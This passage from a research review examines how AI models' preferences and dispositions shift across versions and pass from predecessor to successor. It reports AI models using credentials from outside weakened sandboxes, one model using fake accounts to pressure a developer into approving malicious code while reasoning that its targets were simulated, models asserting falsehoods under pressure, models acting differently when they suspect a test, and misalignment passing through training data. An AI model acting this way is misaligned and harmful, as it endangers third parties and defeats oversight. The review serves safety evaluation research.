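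The models' refusals are more informative. Models often declined to choose for the user, and Slama and colleagues repeated each question up to 100 times until they got a valid answer. All five models refused more often when the pair included entities they ranked low. Their stated reasons could hide this pattern. Model B, for example, cited a need to stay neutral in about nine out of ten refusals, however it ranked the entities. However, low-ranked entities may also be more controversial. Training models to avoid controversy could then produce both the low rankings and the refusals, without either causing the other.

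### Accuracy on tasks

Slama and colleagues used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, to test whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work. The user told the model that a correct answer would win a prize, which the user would donate to a named entity. The table shows how strongly each model's preferences correlated with its behaviour. A positive number means that the model did more for the entities it preferred, by recommending them more, refusing less or answering more accurately.

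| Model | Donation advice | Refusals to advise | BoolQ accuracy | BoolQ refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.15 | did not refuse |
| B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 | did not refuse |
| C | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.24 | −0.54 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

The accuracy correlations for Models B and C are clear, while those for A and E are indistinguishable from zero. On these 9,427 questions, Model D's negative correlation missed the threshold the researchers set in advance, but it passed on a separate set of 3,270. Even a strong correlation can reflect a tiny effect. Model C's accuracy was 88.9% for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 answers.

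Slama and colleagues then tested the models on 53 general tasks and 16 cybersecurity challenges that require several steps and the use of tools. They found no significant difference in any model's performance between its five favourite and five least favourite entities. These tests could have missed a substantial effect. Assuming independent runs and a success rate near 50%, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of at least about 5 percentage points on the general tasks and 10 on the cybersecurity challenges, many times the effect on BoolQ. Slama and colleagues also note that they did not directly measure sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

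### Preferred outcomes as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman offered models the outcomes they had said they preferred. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting political policies. Each model then entered a writing competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The tasks were essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese.

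For each comparison, the model wrote one text for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other AI models judged which text was better without seeing the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman collected 8,400 such pairs and used the same judging procedure to test other changes to the prompt. The win rates leave out ties.

| Prompt | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
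|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make the greatest effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome made no detectable difference to the writing overall, or in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Telling the models to try hard improved the writing in 25 of the 28. The judges picked a winner in only 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs, and the ties further limit how large an effect preferences could have. If the true win rate were 53.6%, the top of the interval, the text for the preferred outcome would be better in about 25% of all pairs and worse in about 21%.

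A larger difference in utility did not clearly raise the odds of winning either. Each extra unit multiplied the odds by an estimated 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. On a coding benchmark, models solved 57.7% of problems when the incentive was a preferred outcome, 59.5% when it was a dispreferred one and 57.3% when there was no incentive.

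### Why the harmful outcomes matter

The models might have ignored the sentence about the sponsor. The effort instruction can't rule this out, because it is a direct command. Zhou and Ackerman therefore tried harmful causes that models had probably learned to reject in training. They removed refusals and compared the remaining texts with ones written for a competition with no sponsor. The models wrote worse for the harmful causes, so they had read the sentence, and its content could affect their work.

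This does not show that the models treat outcomes as incentives. Safety training may make a model write shorter and weaker text whenever a prompt mentions something harmful, even if the model doubts that the sponsor exists. The harmful causes were also much worse than most of the low-ranked outcomes. In three of the four areas, even the low-ranked outcomes were good ones, such as saving one person from Norway instead of 60 from Ethiopia. Only the policies included outcomes that a model might object to, such as a total ban on abortion. The main comparison could therefore easily miss a model that works less hard only when it objects to the result.

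### Three explanations for the gap

The fitted utilities could be artefacts of the survey format, real preferences that do not act as incentives, or incentives that these tasks could not reveal.

If fitted utilities are artefacts, they should change with the format and predict little outside it. Hung's finding that most of the differences between models depend on the format supports this, and so does a comparison of surveys with games. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) fitted utilities to three models' answers in 15 surveys and to their moves in three games with a partner. In one game, each token a player contributes returns less than a token to that player but more than a token to the pair. The utilities fitted to the surveys gave the partner's earnings about as much weight as the model's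 own, while those fitted to the games gave them almost none. In the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for, the models still earned more for themselves than the survey utilities predicted.

Abels and colleagues also found that a model of behaviour fitted in one game helped to predict choices in another. The language models were following the same persona instructions in both games, which may explain part of this. But their choices evidently had some structure that the surveys did not capture.

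Medical decisions show a similar gap between what models say and what they do. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the probability that a patient was ill, and separately choose whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of illness is 30%, the expected loss is 0.7 for diagnosing and 1.2 for ruling the illness out, so the best choice is to defer. At 60%, the expected loss for diagnosing is only 0.4, so the best choice is to diagnose.

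Yamin and colleagues inferred the costs that best explained the models' choices. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the inferred costs matched 82.2% of decisions, while the costs the model reported when asked matched 24.2%. The comparison favours the inferred costs, because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions. The inferred costs also changed when the prompt stated the probability of illness, so even a utility function fitted to real decisions may hold only for one way of presenting them.

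The format can't be the whole explanation, though. All five models that Slama and colleagues tested refused more often for entities they ranked low, and the survey didn't offer refusal as an option.

If the models instead have real preferences that don't act as incentives, those preferences should affect what a model recommends or chooses, but not how well it works. Most of the evidence fits this, though the small accuracy differences in Models B and C count against a strict version of it.

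An experiment on older models appears to contradict Zhou and Ackerman's result more strongly. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) asked five models how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The ratings correlated with the judged quality of the work at 0.33 to 0.41, and models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. But the tasks ranged from planning a holiday to counting to a billion, and a model may simply give higher ratings to tasks it does well. When Nahum and colleagues kept the task the same and changed the incentive, the results were closer to Zhou and Ackerman's. Promising $1,000 had uneven effects on quality. Telling a model that its effort would make no real difference reliably lowered quality, but that prompt also said there was no point in trying hard, which is nearly an instruction not to.

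The remaining possibility is that the tasks were too insensitive. Larger differences in utility or more time to reason might then have brought out an effect, but Zhou and Ackerman found that neither did. Their effort instruction also showed that the models had room to improve. A better version of this explanation, which Slama and colleagues suggest for their own results, is that helpfulness training makes models work well for any user and so masks their preferences. Preferences might then have more effect on a model that works for a long time without a user. Neither study tested this adequately, and Zhou and Ackerman did not include the most capable models.

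The evidence so far best fits the view that models' preferences guide some of their choices but have little effect on their effort. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences that look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. Their experiment supports this for the quality of a model's writing, but a misaligned system could do much of its harm through its choices. For example, an agent's decision about whose request to handle first is more like the donation question than the essay competition.

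### What this means for comparing versions

Two versions with the same fitted utilities may still act differently. Models C and D came from the same company, and preferences predicted their donation advice equally well. But on BoolQ, C refused more often for entities it ranked low, while D refused more often for entities it ranked high. If D were C's successor and had the same ranking, the survey would show a correlation of 1, yet users raising money for the top-ranked entities would get the fewest refusals from C and the most from D. Abels and colleagues add that agents with similar priorities can differ in foresight, consistency and how readily they repeat their previous moves.

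Versions can also have different utilities but act alike. Among the outcomes involving religion, DeepSeek V3.2 gave its highest utility to saving 1,000 Christians, and GPT-5.4 mini to saving 1,000 atheists. Neither wrote detectably better for the outcomes it preferred, so a difference in their surveyed utilities could have no effect on their writing.

An evaluator therefore needs to repeat both the survey and the behavioural test on each version. The test should include the effort instruction each time, because a more capable successor may already write so well that the judges can't recognise any improvement, and a null result would then mean little. The test also needs a large sample. Zhou and Ackerman pooled seven models, with 1,200 pairs each, to get an interval of about ±2.5 points. With 1,200 pairs per version, the interval would be about ±6.5 points for one version and ±9 points for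 the difference between two.

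## Comparisons of released model versions

Developers don't plant known objectives in the models they release, so a comparison of public versions has no right answer to check against. It also can't isolate the cause of a difference, because a developer may change the pretraining, the fine-tuning and the model's size in the same release. But these comparisons cover the systems people use, and some draw on real conversations.

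### Values in real conversations

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) compares Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 using 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. The researchers sampled about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language, covering the 20 most used languages on Claude.ai.

An earlier Anthropic study had produced a list of 3,307 values that Claude expresses. The researchers grouped similar values by hand, which reduced the list to 339, and had Claude label each one as present or absent in every conversation. They looked for values that tend to appear together. For example, replies that express warmth often also express encouragement, but less often express accuracy. They used these patterns to compute four axes, each running between two groups of values. The table shows the average positions of the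 two Opus versions, in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations. Where it gives no number, only the direction is known.

| Axis | Typical values at each end | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation; harm reduction | 0.09 towards deference | 0.24 towards caution |
| Warmth or rigour | Encouragement; accuracy | 0.10 towards rigour | towards rigour |
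| Depth or brevity | Nuance; compliance | 0.08 towards brevity | 0.23 towards depth |
| Candour or execution | Intellectual honesty; results | towards execution | towards candour |

People who want comfort may choose a different model from people who want their code reviewed, so a raw comparison would mix differences between the models with differences between their users. The researchers adjusted for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed, but other differences between users may remain.

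The shifts are small compared with the variation between conversations. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are 0.33 standard deviations apart on deference and caution. If positions follow a normal distribution, a random Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a random Opus 4.6 one about 59% of the time. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference, though, because each model has over 100,000 conversations and the sampling error is only about 0.003 standard deviations. On this axis, Opus 4.6 is much closer to Sonnet 4.6, at 0.14 towards deference, than to Opus 4.7. The same is true on the depth and brevity axis.

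The four axes together capture 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed. Some of the remaining variation is probably labelling noise, but it could also include a real change between versions. The axes also reflect what varies most in ordinary conversations, which rarely raise questions such as whether to accept shutdown. Two versions could therefore have the same position on all four axes and still differ in the dispositions that matter most for safety.

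The labels also can't separate values from competence. Opus 4.7 stood out for challenging false assumptions, warning of risks unprompted and admitting its own errors. It may value accuracy more than Opus 4.6 did, or it may notice more errors. Anthropic notes that the results match what users and staff say about the models, which suggests that the differences are real but doesn't explain them.

The values also varied with language. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and the most rigour in English and Russian. A comparison of versions therefore needs the same mix of languages for each version. Anthropic's sample had this, but it gave every language equal weight, so the averages do not describe what a typical user sees.

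### Standard tests across generations

Outside researchers can give the same test to several versions of a model, though they can't read private conversations. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of four families of small open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They used 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, covering truthfulness, social bias, toxicity and refusals. Comparing each generation with the next on each benchmark gave 40 changes in score.

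Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points, ignoring direction. To estimate how much of this was noise, Fan and colleagues simulated models whose true accuracy never changed, and got an average of 2.2 points. The simulation treats all answers as independent, so this figure is approximate. Scores fell in 19 of the 40 cases, so newer models were hardly more likely to score higher than lower. The changes also varied widely between model families. Mistral's truthfulness score stayed between 50% and 51.2% for three generations, while Qwen's fell from 51.3% to 24.7% from one generation to the next.

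A model can score lower for reasons other than valuing truth less. Fan and colleagues ran compressed versions of the models, used non-standard forms of four of the benchmarks, and limited replies to 64 tokens. One of their three prompts asked the model to elaborate and counted the last option letter in the reply as its answer. A newer model that gave a longer explanation could reach the token limit before finishing and be scored incorrectly. Three of the eight steps between generations also changed the model's size, though the average change in score was similar when the researchers excluded those steps.

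*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) found a more consistent direction of change in commercial models. The test consists of short passages with a gap and five options for filling it, scored from 1 to 5. On 14 of its 18 scales, a higher score indicates more of a fault, such as deferring to authority or presenting two sides as equal when the evidence is not. Across four major version changes, one each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, the newer model scored lower on 26 of 30 comparisons. Across three smaller updates, the newer model scored lower on only 12 of 22, about what chance would produce.

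If the comparisons are independent, the chance of getting 26 out of 30 by luck is about 3 in 100,000. But several of the scales measure kinds of sycophancy, and all 30 comparisons come from four pairs of models. If each pair counts as one observation, four results in the same direction would happen by chance one time in 16. The count also ignores the size of each change. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5, deference to authority fell from 1.73 to 1.51, but false balance fell only from 1.45 to 1.40. These two models also belong to different product lines, so the newer generation may not be the only cause of the change.

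Newer models may have fewer of these faults, or they may be better at recognising which option the test's designer would approve of. Another of Bosnjakovic's results fits the second explanation. Developers' average scores ranked in much the same order across the scales that measure faults, with Anthropic's models usually among the best. On scales with no right answer, such as attitudes to existing institutions, there was no clear order, but only three such scales had complete data, which is too few to rule out a consistent order. Bosnjakovic also ran each test only once per model, and has not shown that the scores predict behaviour elsewhere.

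In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both the average and the spread of each model's answers. They put 150,000 survey queries to each of 106 models and scored the answers on ten scales from a psychological theory of human values, including security, achievement and stimulation. They report that answers vary less in later generations of the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, and that the average also shifts. They therefore call the model version "essential metadata" for any study of values.

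The evidence for tighter clustering is mixed. The GPT series starts with GPT-2, a text predictor from 2019, whose answers may be scattered only because it couldn't follow a survey. Among the chat models, the measured spread grew from 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.150 for GPT-5. The apparent tightening comes from plots that reduce the ten scales to two dimensions, which can distort the spread of the points.

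Stimulation ranked highest for all six GPT models whose profiles Zhang and colleagues list, and also for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Anthropic. Someone comparing only the GPT models could easily mistake this common preference for an inherited one.

### Peer review by successive versions

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) shows a clearer case of drift, in a task with practical consequences. Guo had 20 models review the same 24 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, before it had made its decisions. Published decisions would have been a poor test because models remember them. Given only the titles of older papers, Opus 5.5 named the first author correctly all 27 times that it offered a name. The models rated each submission from 1 to 4, and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as a vote to accept.

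| Reviewer | Votes to accept |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

When Guo ran Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 again, only one paper crossed the threshold for each, so noise did not cause the difference between them. In a larger test on 183 randomly chosen submissions, the share of votes to accept was 52 percentage points lower for Opus 5.5. Telling the models to accept about 30% of papers widened the gap, with Opus 4.6 accepting 92% and Opus 5.5 still accepting 12%. Gemini models also became much stricter, but OpenAI's models accepted between 0% and 29% of papers in every generation tested.

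The two Opus versions agreed much more on how papers ranked than on how many to accept. Guo asked them to place each of 57 other papers on a percentile scale, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.73. Repeated runs had a correlation of 0.87 for one version and 0.94 for the other, so correcting for noise raises the correlation between versions to roughly 0.8. Their acceptance rates on these papers still differed by 44 percentage points. An evaluator who looked only at the correlation would conclude that the versions had similar standards, even though they would make very different decisions about papers near the threshold.

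Guo then tried to find where the difference arose. A reviewer has to notice a paper's faults and also decide how much they matter. Guo removed the scores and recommendations from both versions' reviews of 79 papers, leaving only the critiques, and had each version rate both sets. On these papers, Opus 5.5's original reviews had accepted 51 points fewer than Opus 4.6's. The gap has three parts:

- Replacing Opus 4.6's critiques with Opus 5.5's lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points, averaged over the two versions as raters.
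- Given the same critique, Opus 5.5 was more lenient, which raised the rate by 14 points.
- Both versions were kinder in their original reviews than when rating their own critiques, but Opus 5.5 less so, which lowered the rate by 30 points.

Competence probably explains some of the change in the critiques. After Guo rewrote them all in neutral language, the critiques by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. A model from OpenAI judged that the papers' text supported 83% of Opus 5.5's points and 87% of Opus 4.6's. Opus 5.5 was therefore finding many more real faults, with little loss of accuracy. But this check did not assess how serious the faults were. If Opus 5.5 lists more trivial faults, it may have a different objective when reviewing, as well as a greater ability to find faults.

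The change in strictness from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 also depends on whether the models see the paper or only the critique, so no single number would describe it. For 22 of the 79 papers, Guo had the models rate the critiques both with and without the paper. Opus 5.5 was 17 points more lenient than Opus 4.6 when the models saw only the critique, but 14 points harsher when they also saw the paper.

These shifts also matter for safety tests that use a language model as judge. If an evaluator updates the judge and the tested model at the same time, a change in the judge's standards will look like a change in the tested model.

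### Unannounced updates

Keeping the judge fixed may be difficult if a provider changes a model without changing its name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a possible case. One model answered questions using various strategies, GPT-4o picked the better answers, and the winning strategies became more likely. Liu measured how much practice on text tasks altered the strategies used later on image-related tasks. The average effect was 1.18 in May 2026 (anything above 0.5 counts as strong). In June, under the same model identifier, it was exactly zero in all eight runs. Liu concluded that OpenAI had silently updated GPT-4o.

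The evidence for this is weak. Liu accessed GPT-4o through an intermediary, which may have caused the problem. When Liu repeated the experiment through another service on 27 June, the strong effect returned. Exact zeros in every run also suggest a technical fault, and Liu had discarded zeros from another GPT-4o test as a data error.

Even a false alarm like this shows why evaluators need to monitor the service as well as the model. They can repeat a fixed set of questions on a schedule and compare any change in the answers with the noise from a null test. If they find a change, running the same questions through a second provider would help show whether the model or the service caused it.

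### Developers' own tests

Developers can test for dangerous behaviour that rarely appears in ordinary conversations. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes one such test from Anthropic. Siren gives a model a routine task in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. The researchers deliberately weaken the sandbox and place something outside it that would help with the task. Recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but once outside they misbehave far less often than earlier models did.

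*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the newest model continued this improvement. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The rates for Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are well below a fifth, so they probably measure how a model used what it found, rather than every time it reached outside.

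The fall from 39% is far too large to be noise in any reasonably sized test, so the figures show a large improvement since Mythos 5. They show no measurable difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, because an evaluator would need about 120,000 independent scenarios per model to reliably distinguish 3.1% from 3.3%.

A change in objective is only one possible reason for the improvement. A more capable model may finish the task without outside help, and so have less reason to use what it finds. Anthropic also uses Siren to decide which behaviours to address. If developers train against failures that a test reveals, later models may improve more on that test than in other situations.

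Instructions also affect how a model behaves. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, could make models reach outside it up to 96% less often. A reduction of that size would take a model from doing so in 25% of cases to 1%. Two versions with the same dispositions could therefore appear very different if they were tested with different instructions.

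Other measures have moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often complies with instructions to assert things it knows to be false. Anthropic's monitoring of the model's use found no sandbagging, openly malicious actions or long-term deception. This evidence is valuable because it comes from actual use rather than an artificial scenario, but it covers only the situations that arose and the behaviour the monitors could recognise.

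Developers' overall risk ratings are even harder to interpret as comparisons of objectives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Such a rating depends on a model's capabilities as well as its tendencies, so it can rise from one model to the next even if the objective stays the same.

The choice of reference model also affects the conclusion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, but bases part of its risk assessment on a comparison with Fable 5, a more capable model that Anthropic had already rated as very low risk. The card reports that Opus 5 showed "no new concerning alignment properties". This supports the claim that Opus 5 is no more dangerous than Fable 5, but does not show that it has the same dispositions as Opus 4.8.

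### Evaluation awareness

The main limit on all these safety tests is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a successor recognises tests more often than its predecessor, and behaves better when it does, it will score higher even if it behaves no better in real use.

Awareness of being tested appears to be rising in Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses results from Anthropic's automated audits. An investigator with access to a model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge scored how strongly that activity linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made. The link was clear in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

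*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a much higher figure using a different measure. A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The two figures are compatible, because a model can consider that possibility without acting on it. The tests also used different scenarios, and the released model may differ from the version AISI tested.

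How much of the improvement awareness could explain depends on which figure is closer to the share of cases in which it changes what the model does. Suppose a model would misuse what it finds outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, as Mythos 5 did, but never does so when it acts on a suspicion that it is being tested. If it acts on that suspicion in 43% of scenarios, the measured rate falls to 22%, so awareness explains less than half of the improvement to 3.1%. If it does so in 96% of scenarios, the rate falls to 1.6%, and awareness alone could explain all of the improvement. Nobody has published that share for Mythos 5.2. cheema criticises Anthropic for measuring how common awareness is without estimating how much it changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

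The direction of the effect is uncertain because a model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

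A model can use the belief that nothing is real to excuse misconduct, whereas believing that someone is checking may encourage it to behave well. A single rate of evaluation awareness counts both beliefs together. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The possible reasons are improved training and greater awareness of being evaluated.

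Comparing transcripts in which a model suspected a test with those in which it didn't would not fully resolve the disagreement, because the most contrived scenarios may be both the easiest to recognise and the most tempting. A better experiment would keep the task the same and vary how realistic it looks, or suppress the internal activity linked to suspicion and rerun the same scenarios. Evaluators would have to do this for both the predecessor and the successor to learn whether awareness affects them differently.

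Until someone does this, bad results deserve more weight than good ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. Good behaviour is less informative if the model may be behaving well because it suspects it is being watched. The sandbox results are therefore stronger evidence that Mythos 5 had a problem than that Mythos 5.2 doesn't have one.

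## How a predecessor's objectives reach its successor

A model fine-tuned from its predecessor probably inherits much of the predecessor's objective along with its parameters. The lasting difference between Qwen and Llama in how they weigh honesty against kindness suggests this. A successor pretrained from scratch doesn't inherit those parameters, but its predecessor can still influence it through training data, through decisions the predecessor makes while helping to build it, and through people who reuse the old specification and tests. Researchers have run training experiments on influence through data, while the evidence for the other routes comes from hypothetical choices, argument and simulation.

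### Training on a predecessor's outputs

According to *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, developers probably train most new models partly on answers and reasoning from earlier models. They select most of this material because it is correct, so one might expect it to pass on only skills.

Alex Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model trained on another model's outputs can acquire preferences that those outputs never mention. They gave one model, the teacher, a preference for a particular animal, such as the owl, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student was a copy of the model they had used to make the teacher. When the teacher preferred owls, the student came to prefer them too. Cloud and colleagues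 called this effect subliminal learning.

The effect can be large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a million number sequences from a cat-preferring Qwen teacher named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student trained on the same numbers named the cat in only a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

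A proof by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain why a shared base model matters so much. In simplified form, suppose the teacher's training moved its parameters from θ to θ + Δ. The student starts at θ and takes a small step to bring its output on some prompt closer to the teacher's. Let g be the gradient, which records how much the output changes with each parameter. The gap between the two outputs is then about g·Δ, and the student's step is η(g·Δ)g, where η is a small positive number. Multiplying this step by Δ shows whether it points the same way as the teacher's change:

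η(g·Δ)g · Δ = η(g·Δ)²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. For example, let Δ be (3, 1), and suppose the preference for owls increases with the first parameter. On a number prompt with g = (1, 1) and η = 0.1, the student's step is (0.4, 0.4), so its preference for owls grows. In a student with a different base model, the first parameter may have nothing to do with owls. The argument concerns overall movement, so a particular trait may not carry over.

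Owain Evans, one of Cloud's co-authors, said in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that the numbers carry a "fingerprint" of the model that produced them.

### How much depends on the shared base

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common. They used small Pythia and OLMo models and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median gain in those cases.

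| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base model is therefore not strictly necessary, but without one the effect is usually small and may be absent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals in both directions between Qwen and OLMo models and found no transfer.

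The barrier is weaker when the student learns from more than numbers. Tang and colleagues also had students write ordinary text and trained them to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next token, a method that developers increasingly use. The preference then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of this transfer probably came through the probability of the animal's own name. When the researchers removed animal names from the calculation in a related experiment, almost nothing passed from one Pythia model to a larger one. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* also cites work by Andrew Draganov and colleagues (2026) in which transfer through ordinary language occurred between model families.

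A model can pass on harmful traits in the same way as a preference for owls. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that a misaligned teacher can pass on its misalignment through answers that another model has filtered. Transfer was strongest when the data came from the teacher's own model family, but it was still substantial when the data came from a different family. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines a related problem, "hereditary traits", in a version of Gemini that had received only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on example answers. These traits include blackmail in a highly contrived test and confusion about dates. Removing examples with undesirable properties often worked surprisingly poorly.

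### Ten generations of students

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether a trait survives repeated transmission. They trained a Qwen model on text that favoured owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers the owl-trained model generated. They repeated this for ten generations, each time training a fresh copy on the previous student's numbers. They ran three such chains and asked every model to choose an animal. The owl-trained models always named the owl. First-generation students named it 56% of the time, and the rate then fell more slowly, reaching 21% in the tenth generation. The original model never named it in 300 answers.

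These chains were favourable cases. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter. The share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% among eight teachers that differed only in their random seeds and had equally strong preferences for owls. In a fourth chain, the teacher wrote so much text in place of numbers that little training data remained, and the preference disappeared.

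A student could also have the preference without showing it. When the researchers removed the standard system prompt, the tenth-generation students never named the owl in 180 answers. But their internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as the teachers', by more than a quarter as much. Adding a student's shift to the original model's activity made that model name the owl in 19% of its answers, even without the system prompt. An evaluator who tested the successor under different instructions from those used in training could therefore wrongly conclude that it had not inherited a trait.

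### Text about AI in the training data

A predecessor can also influence its successor through what people write about the predecessor. If a model learns from its training data that AI systems deceive their operators, it may act that way when told it is an AI system. This effect is known as self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on that text with most material about AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. All four models then answered questions with one aligned and one misaligned option. The table shows how often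 each model chose the misaligned option. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the middle column but not those in the last.

| Training data | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had a large effect that extended to new situations, while those about misaligned AI had a small effect that did not. Choosing at random would result in misconduct 50% of the time, so even the model trained on the documents about misaligned AI had no real leaning towards it.

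Tice and colleagues then trained all four models in the same way to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. With a system prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the model trained on text about aligned AI still chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about misaligned AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

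OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a test of the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers added them in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the final training. One copy of the model received 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another 230,000 about misaligned AI, and a third neither. The researchers then trained all three to reason through mathematics and coding problems, with no safety training.

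On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together. On most tests of conversation, the copy trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy that had seen neither. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, such as coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

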